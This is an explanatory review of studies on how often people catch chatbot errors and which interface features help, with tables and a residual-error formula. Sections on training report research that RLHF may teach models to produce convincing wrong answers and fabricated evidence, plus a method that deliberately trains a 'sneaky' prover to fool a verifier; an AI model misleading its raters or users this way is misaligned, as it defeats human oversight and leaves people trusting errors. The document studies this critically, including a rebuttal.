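In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its answer. Everyone got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, one requirement was that the lock be in place within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, then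 recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout, so people could find the error without looking anything up.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers in which the user named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
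| Satisfaction with the chatbot (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in how often users named the error (*p* = 0.14). So the experiment shows that people accepted more faulty answers after questions, but it doesn't show that they became worse at spotting the errors. They read faster and felt less need to check, but they didn't trust the chatbot more in general.

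People who had answered the chatbot's questions also accepted more of the correct answers, because they asked for fewer changes based on personal taste (11% of answers, compared with 19% without questions). The chatbot had already taken their taste into account. On the bell-curve measure, both groups separated correct answers from faulty ones about equally well (65% without questions, 68% with them), although some rejections reflected taste rather than suspicion.

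The subject of the error also mattered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted the whole answer when the error concerned something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They named the error 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. The exchange may make a topic feel settled, or a paragraph that follows the user's stated preference may look right. Either way, the user had confirmed a preference for self-installation and then didn't notice the delivery date.

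The experiment gave both groups the same number of faulty answers, but in real use the chatbot's questions should prevent some errors. Users accepted 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them. Because 39 is three-quarters of 52, users would accept fewer errors in total if the questions cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter. That seems achievable when a request is vague, but less likely when the user has already explained everything relevant.

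At the end, the researchers pointed out each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the error, 90% where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% where they said they had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they suspected, but a vague suspicion evidently made very little difference to whether they kept the paragraph. In addition, 143 participants had said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

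Before the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot to decide what kind of error to use. Each of 21 people saw one answer that broke a requirement and one with a factual error that contradicted an attached source. Six people found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error. The researchers used broken requirements in the main experiment because hardly anyone would have caught factual errors, so its detection rates are for the kind of error that was easier to find in the pilot. With so few people the difference could be chance, but it fits the earlier guess that false facts are among the hardest errors to notice.

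Other questions might encourage users to check the answer. Heikkilä's *A chatbot that asks questions* describes research suggesting that people think more critically about a chatbot's statements when it presents them in a way that makes users engage with them. For example, "Does this arrive before your deadline?" would make the user look at the requirements again, whereas "Do you want to install it yourself?" helps the chatbot write an answer.

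### Training that rewards looking right

The training on people's ratings described in the first section is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then trains the chatbot's model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss an error, the training rewards the model for it. In principle, this could teach a model to produce errors that people miss.

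Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens in practice. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In one, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table shows how often participants accepted wrong output.

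| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of answers to similar questions | 41% | 65% |
| Reading: general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programming: passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but they made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests. The version from before training had passed 58%, but it usually failed the first test a student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless.

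This result became well known, but in December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of it may come from serious bugs. In the reading task, the code had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to be right and can only learn to be persuasive. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate, and they found no evidence that it taught the model to mislead.

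They re-ran only one of the three setups, the one based on general preferences, and acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. The programming result also came from an artificial reward that used two easy tests in place of human judgement. The incentive Wen and colleagues described is real, since people do approve of some wrong answers. But its effect on models in ordinary training is unknown, and the jump from 47% to 70% shouldn't be used to estimate it.

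### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its answers harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for getting the final answer right. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its working eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

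Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which judges them. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. On some problems its instructions are to be helpful, and it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convincing. On others its instructions are to be sneaky, and it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

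In the version that worked best, the researchers subtracted the batch average from the verifier's score for each solution. A solution at or below average earned −1. A solution above average earned its adjusted score if it suited the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and lost that amount if it didn't. The sneaky solutions train the verifier to get better at finding flaws, which pushes the helpful prover to write solutions that a weaker judge can confirm are correct.

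Ideally, the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. In the terms used for human users, the verifier would have a false alarm rate of zero and a detection rate of 100%. No real model achieves this, but the verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds.

The training was meant to help a small model, but it also helped people. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were right much more often than the original model's, and people could judge them about as well. They were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds, although that finding comes from a pilot with design flaws. Someone could misuse the same method to produce very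 convincing errors.

A developer could avoid the tax by letting a model work out the answer by any method and then having it write a separate explanation for the reader to check. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so the developer could in principle train only the final explanation to be checkable. That explanation would need to reflect the facts that make the answer right, whether or not it described how the model got there.

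Researchers have only shown the method to work on school maths, where they knew every right answer and a reader can check a solution from the text alone. It would help less with the Arizona deadline, because nobody can work out "five calendar days" by reasoning from the question. For facts like that, training a model to hedge accurately is more promising. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes one such method from 2025, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Eikema and colleagues used it to train models further, which brought the models' hedges closer to their actual confidence.

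## Interface features and warnings that prompt checking

Without changing the model, a company can also add links to its answers, highlight doubtful words or put a warning under the chat box. A good feature leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones.

A feature that leads users to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones can still be worth having if the chatbot is wrong often enough. Suppose it raises the detection rate by *D* percentage points and the false alarm rate by *F*. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the feature helps only when the share of wrong answers is above *F*/(*D* + *F*). If *D* is 20 and *F* is 10, more than one in three answers must be wrong, which is far more than current chatbots get wrong on everyday questions. If *F* is zero, the feature helps at any error rate.

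### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions each. The questions covered general facts, health or law, and maths. Participants could open any source ChatGPT gave them but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of those 13. They rejected only one of its 34 right answers. They then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

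Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant realised this only after checking the sources.

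When ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its sources, they corrected the error seven times and accepted it four times (leaving out any cases in which they settled on a different wrong answer). People checked sources 30 times in all, but many of those answers were right to begin with, so four out of 30 understates how often checking failed to catch an error.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults and gave each eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but again could not search.

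| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance that a right answer seems better than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 45% |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 53% |

The last column uses the same bell-curve assumptions as before. Its values are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

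Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links on their own led people to reject more wrong answers but no more right ones. The apparent drop in rejected right answers could be chance, but links clearly affected wrong answers differently from right ones. Links helped less when the answer also had an explanation.

The links in this experiment were better than many that chatbots provide. All were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information, so a reader who opened one under a wrong answer had a good chance of finding information that contradicted it.

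Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People opened links about as often for wrong answers as for right ones (28% of the time for both when there was no explanation). This fits the finding in *The Decision to Verify* that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. When people opened a link under a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they ignored the links and about 20% when there were none. However, those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

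Links and explanations also reassured people about wrong answers. People wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that had neither, but only 26% of those that had both. A lack of sources could also mislead people into rejecting correct answers. Twenty-nine participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and half of those answers from Theta were right.

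Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People rejected 30% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That seems worth trying, since people accepted the other 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations. But no right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so we don't know how many right answers people would reject because of a mistake in the explanation.

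### Putting the evidence next to the claim

A reader who checks a bare link has to open the page, find the relevant sentence and compare it with the answer. A chatbot could do the first two steps by quoting the sentence beside the claim it supports. Nobody seems to have compared quotations with bare links in the same experiment, but two related studies suggest what matters.

In the fact-checking experiment *Show Me the Evidence*, people could read the evidence documents alongside the model's answer. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not increase overreliance, possibly because the evidence was so easy to access. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its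 explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence, so the people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to read it.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model highlight facts in the user's question and the parts of its answer that used them. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers faster and more accurately, but they also tended to convince people that wrong answers were right. A highlight shows that the model used a fact, but the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

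A quotation from an independent page gives the reader something the model didn't write, which should make support harder to fake. Requiring one could also stop some errors before anyone sees them. In the Munich case, Google's first source contained no passage supporting the accusation. But for the Arizona deadline, an outdated page would still provide a matching quotation, so the reader would also need to see the page's date.

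### Highlighting doubtful words

Highlighting is meant to show users which part of an answer to check. The software must first find the doubtful part, usually in one of two ways.

One way to highlight uncertain words uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio and colleagues calculated each word's uncertainty by subtracting the geometric mean of its token probabilities from 1. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so its uncertainty is 40%. They shaded the background of words red, using darker shades for higher uncertainty.

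But the probability a model assigns to a word is not the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "must" and "has to", a choice that makes no difference to a voter, and then assign a high probability to "business days" even if that is wrong.

The other way is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If it writes "five business days" in six answers and "five calendar days" in four, the software highlights the deadline. This method can ignore differences in wording, but *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that it rates a wrong claim as highly certain when the model repeats that claim every time. Readers may also wrongly assume that text without highlights has been checked.

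Two experiments tested highlights based on token probabilities, with opposite results. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 American graduates difficult medical questions and let them check the answers online. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 Americans two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and had them estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers highlighted words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The table leaves out Bo and colleagues' bean estimates and the cases in their study where the advice matched the participant's first answer.

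| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, no highlights | 48% | 17% |
| Medical questions, highlights | 43% | 11% |
| Reasoning questions, no highlights | 44% | 34% |
| Reasoning questions, highlights | 62% | 48% |

Highlights made people more trusting in the first experiment and less trusting in the second. They did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones in either experiment. The bell-curve measure rose from 74% to 76% for the medical questions and from 57% to 60% for the reasoning questions. If the second set of figures held in general, highlighting would reduce mistakes only when more than 44% of answers were wrong.

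Perhaps the graduates assumed the unhighlighted text had been checked, while the reasoning group saw a lot of red highlighting and distrusted the whole answer. Neither explanation has been tested, but Bo and colleagues' participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and it gave them less confidence.

When Villavicencio and colleagues instead gave each step of the reasoning its own uncertainty score, people opened links for 32% of the answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. The drop in searches was mostly for right answers. With step scores, people searched for 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones, so they seem to have searched more selectively. Their final answers were no more accurate, and the study had only 48 people in each group, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

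In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to how factual it was. Those who had rated the model as accurate trusted it less once the colours showed its errors. But the researchers had written the answer and the scores by hand, so the experiment shows how people might react to highlighting that marks errors correctly. Real highlighting can be wrong, and people respond to wrong signals too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, arbitrary confidence labels affected ratings as much as accuracy did.

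### Check buttons and several answers at once

A button that checks an answer could cut the time needed for checking from ten minutes to a few seconds. Liao and Sundar tested one in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a prepared set and received a wrong answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

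In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes a study in which people found a chatbot's answers more credible when it was more conversational. This fits the effect of a warm tone in *The Decision to Verify*. The researchers also divided participants into four groups. One saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, another could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press that button to continue, and the last had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press it did.

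That is far more than the 12% of ChatGPT references that students clicked in Ouyang and Narechania's experiment. The task was unusual, though, because people thought they were testing a health product and saw only one answer. People who chose to press the button may also have been doubtful already. An experiment can avoid this problem by making everyone press it, but in daily use people would probably soon press it without reading the result.

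The bigger gap in the evidence is that every answer was wrong, so a button that only made people distrust the chatbot would have looked like a complete success. Before a company adopts such a button, someone should also test it on right answers, using a checking tool that sometimes makes mistakes.

Interfaces can also show several answers to the same question side by side, so that users can see whether the answers agree. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that this had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought the system was. Some participants compared the answers to check them, but disagreement didn't always worry people, and some apparently took it as a sign that the model knew more.

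Comparing several answers from one model also has the blind spot described in *SpanUQ*. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, people became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer repeatedly, and a mistake that the model makes every time would also make them more confident. An answer from a different model would be a better check, although different models can make the same mistakes.

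### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think as they make it. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. With an AI system, the user might have to answer before seeing its advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, using 199 people and a simulated AI that was not a language model. Participants looked at photos of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The others had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

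When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one only 8% of the time. With forcing, these figures were 48% and 27%. People without the AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well.

Averaged over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. Participants got 57% of ingredients right with it and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

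People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses features based on user ratings would therefore tend to drop the ones that prevent errors.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% at choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the right replacement. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) at choosing the ingredient alone, so the evidence for a gap is mixed.

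With language models, answering first has worked less well. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, including the people who saw plain advice. When that advice was wrong and contradicted their own answer to a reasoning question, they still switched to it 56% of the time. They had good reason to doubt themselves, since only 36% of first answers were right. A first answer is useful for checking only if it is likely to be right. The English schoolchildren who caught most of a robot's wrong sums had also answered first, but most of them could do the sums.

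Bo and colleagues also tried withholding the chatbot's conclusion. On the reasoning questions, the chatbot argued for an answer without stating it, and people rejected 63% of the wrong advice, up from 44%. They also rejected 42% of the right advice, up from 34%, though that increase could be due to chance. With the bean jars, the chatbot left out the last step of its calculation. People then ignored 43% of the advice that would have made their estimate worse or no better, up from 15%, and 33% of the advice that would have improved it, up from 9%. Some evidently decided that working out the missing step wasn't worth the effort. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

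In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document, then write a correct reply. Those who had to write their own version first used less of the AI's text, but this didn't offset the harm its hallucinations did to their replies. In *Who Thinks First?*, unlocking the chatbot only after people had engaged didn't help them spot more flaws either.

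### Notices, disclaimers and lessons

A fixed notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't identify which answers to check, but it might make users read more carefully. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tried a similar notice on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a Tokyo school (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The pupils practised algebra with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox gave hints. Three times during the lessons, some pupils saw a pop-up saying that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others were told only to read the fox's messages carefully.

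The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors and took about as long. Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the warning helped pupils catch one. Oddly, the warning led pupils to ask for more help from the source they had been warned about. They may have wanted to compare its hints. They may also have become less sure of their own work, which would make a wrong hint more dangerous.

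A disclaimer inside every reply is harder to overlook than a notice on the first page. Bo and colleagues added one to all the advice that one group received, reminding people to "verify this information" because the chatbot might not know their situation. On the reasoning questions, people with the disclaimer rejected 56% of the wrong advice, up from 44%, and 29% of the right advice, down from 34%. Their ability to tell the two apart rose from 57% to 69% on the bell-curve measure. This was the only one of the three changes the researchers tried that passed the test.

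The result is surprising because the disclaimer never varies. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult other sources, so the disclaimer could only have made them reread and think. The result may be a fluke, since each person answered just two reasoning questions, the researchers made many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not clearly improve performance with the bean jars. Half of the participants also finished in under ten minutes, whereas a regular user would see the disclaimer thousands of times and probably stop reading it.

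An earlier classroom experiment gives the disclaimer some support. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*) gave 199 students in a Canadian university database course a GPT-4 tutor. The students answered a difficult question, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, and scores fell by 0.14 of a mark without a disclaimer and by 0.05 with one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

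Because the tutor did more harm than good on this question, anything that made students ignore it would have raised their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether the disclaimer made them more selective. Students also became more confident in their answers as their scores fell. Some didn't want to be responsible for checking at all, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

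More specific warnings could tell people which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this with 20 people, recruited from doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions, had a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses, and then looked at the same questions again. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the model would fail.

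There was no comparison group without the lesson, so some of that gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. The results also varied widely by subject. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some of the descriptions to the wrong questions.

Knowing that a model is likely to be wrong doesn't give a user the right answer. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 fails and found that their final answers, with the model's help, became no more accurate. Stringham and colleagues argue that the accuracy of final answers was the wrong measure, because someone can correctly distrust a model and still be unable to solve the problem. That is a fair point about whether the lesson worked, but a voter who needs to know a deadline still needs the correct date.

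Better models also have fewer weak spots that users can be taught to watch for. Stringham and colleagues counted a type of question as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of those questions wrong. In a large set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, so a user who memorised it perfectly would be forewarned of 11.2% of the model's errors.

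A chatbot could show a warning only on topics where it is more likely to be wrong, so that users don't have to remember those topics themselves. On a question about ballots, for example, it could say that election rules change often and link to the county election office. Such a warning would work like a hedge that appears mainly when an answer is likely to be wrong, and users should take longer to start ignoring it than a disclaimer on every reply. It would also avoid the main problem with the short Estonian lesson, which left pupils more suspicious of correct answers.

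### How the features compare

The evidence is not strong for any feature in the table, but so far it is strongest for links to good sources. Most of the experiments used chatbots that were wrong at least half the time.

| Feature | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to good sources | People reject more | No increase in rejections | Moderate: one experiment with 308 people (Kim and colleagues) |
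| Explanations | People reject slightly fewer | People reject fewer | Moderate: same experiment |
| Evidence beside the answer | Helps some people spot misleading explanations | Unclear | Weak: mostly participants' own accounts |
| Highlighted words | Fewer rejections in one experiment, more in another | Same direction as for wrong answers | Moderate evidence that it changes trust, none that it improves judgement |
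| Check button | More scepticism among people who press it | Untested | Weak: every answer was wrong (Liao and Sundar) |
| Several answers at once | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: no clear effect on perceived reliability |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | People reject more | Possibly a small increase in rejections | Moderate for a simulated AI (Buçinca and colleagues), weak for chatbots |
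| Withholding the conclusion | People reject more | People reject more on some tasks | Weak to moderate: two tasks (Bo, Wan and Anderson) |
| One-off or fixed notice | Untested with pupils; a warning icon had no effect on adults | Untested | Weak |
| Disclaimer in every reply | People probably reject more | No clear increase in rejections | Weak: one good result on two questions, partly supported in a classroom |
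| Lessons on where a model fails | Better predictions of failure overall but worse ones in some subjects, and no more accurate final answers | Not measured separately | Weak: 20 people (Stringham and colleagues) and one earlier study |

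## How much error user checking removes

A company that adds links or disclaimers to its chatbot still needs to know how many errors get past its users. This is the residual error, the share of all answers that are wrong and still leave the user with a wrong answer. The steps described so far combine into a short formula:

residual error = *e* × (1 − *q* × *d* × *r*)

Here *e* is the model's error rate, and *q* is the chance that the user questions a wrong answer, which requires both noticing a possible problem and deciding to question it. *d* is the chance that questioning a wrong answer exposes the error, and *r* is the chance that the user then ends up with the right answer or with none. If a voter replaces one wrong deadline with another, that still counts as residual error.

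Because the three chances multiply, a user who succeeds 80% of the time at each step removes only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the errors. To remove 90%, they would need to succeed about 97% of the time at each step.

The next table assumes, for illustration, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that users also reject 5% of the 950 right answers, or about 48. The catch rate is *q* × *d* × *r*.

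| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Right answers rejected for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 8 | about 42 | 6.3 |
| 42% | 21 | 29 | 2.3 |
| 51% (80% at each step) | about 26 | about 24 | 1.9 |

Checking can do net harm. If users replaced every right answer they rejected with a wrong one, those who catch 15% of errors would end up wrong about 90 times in 1,000, compared with 50 times for people who believed everything. In practice, many would find the same answer again elsewhere and lose only a few minutes, but someone who abandons correct medical advice can suffer much greater harm.

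### Why rates from different experiments don't transfer

The 15% and 42% in the table come from experiments, but neither measures how often people catch errors in ordinary use. The statistics learners reported about 15% of their chatbot's errors, and people notice more errors than they report. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, participants named the error in 72% of the cases where they said they had noticed it. If the statistics learners reported the same share of the errors they noticed, they noticed about 21% of all the errors.

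In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants with pay and instant feedback overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers. Some of them then gave another wrong answer, so the share they corrected was lower. They could also check the problems by thinking them through, which isn't possible with a fact such as a filing deadline.

Taking *q* from one experiment and *d* from another can give a badly wrong estimate, even if both experiments are sound. Suppose half of all errors look odd but are hard to look up, so users question 90% of them and expose 10% of those they question. The other half look normal but are easy to look up, so users question 10% and expose 90% of those. Averaged over all errors, *q* and *d* are both 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but users actually expose only 9% of errors. The formula works only if *d* is measured on the errors that users questioned, and *r* on the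 errors that they exposed.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives rough estimates of all three from the same people. When the chatbot asked no questions first, participants later said they had noticed the specific error in 50% of the faulty answers, and had noticed it or suspected something in 73%. So *q* is about 73% and *d* is 50 ÷ 73, or 68%. Participants who had noticed an error asked for a change to the faulty paragraph about 76% of the time. If we use that for *r*, the catch rate is 38%, which would leave 31 of the 50 errors in the example.

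That is probably generous, since two-thirds of the answers were faulty and the requirements stayed on the screen. Users who ask for a change also may not get a correct answer.

People with professional knowledge can still miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

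### Errors that look right to everyone

The formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as separate numbers, but training can change both. Developers fix the errors they and their raters notice, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones people miss.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and users catch half of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, or 34 in all. Training then removes 50 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. Of the 40 that remain, 10 are obvious and 30 are subtle, so users catch eight. The catch rate has fallen from 34% to 20%, even though users still catch the same share of each kind. The number of uncaught errors falls from 66 to 32, but a developer who assumed the old catch rate would have predicted about 26.

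*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the errors remaining in AI-written research should be ones that later reviewers are unlikely to catch, because training on human feedback rewards work that appears correct to human judges. An experiment by Wen and colleagues seemed to show this effect, but other researchers found bugs in the experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

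There is better evidence that people and models find the same questions hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 400 people on questions about facts, reasoning, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

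If these figures cover the same questions, participants were right on about 60% of the questions the model got right and 29% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, both figures would have been about 50%. The participants hadn't seen the model's answers, so those answers can't have misled them. But they could use the web and other AI tools, which may have led them to some of the same wrong answers.

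Xu and colleagues also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was uncertain. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model's top answer was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

The overlap is smaller in some tasks. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged claims on which the model had low confidence. Without the assistant's help, they judged 71.3% correctly when the model's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. When they saw the evidence the model had found, but not its verdict, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%, so the evidence didn't mislead them when the model was wrong.

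People can also do well when they have information that the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores. The call workers avoided many of the resulting mistakes by using other information about each case. Most chatbot users have no comparable source to consult. They may know more than the chatbot about their own symptoms or street, but not about the law on mail ballots.

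Some errors go undetected however good the checking is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated software that flags mistakes in American food aid payments for a human reviewer to correct. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target. When it flagged all of them, only 21 did, because some types of error never appeared in the data it checked. User checking has a similar limit, because users can't catch wrong answers that look right to everyone, such as the Arizona deadline.

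### When errors become rare

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible, so training doesn't remove the effect.

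*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, with an effect size of 1.80 on a scale close to Cohen's *d*. Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not detectably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so 1.80 may be too high.

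Users can catch half as many errors simply because they become less willing to doubt answers. The imaginary user in the first section caught 60% of wrong answers and doubted 10% of right ones. If this user became less suspicious and doubted only 2% of right answers, they would catch 30% of wrong ones, under the usual bell-curve assumptions and with the same ability to tell right from wrong. Becoming less suspicious needn't be careless, since most suspicions are false alarms when errors are rare.

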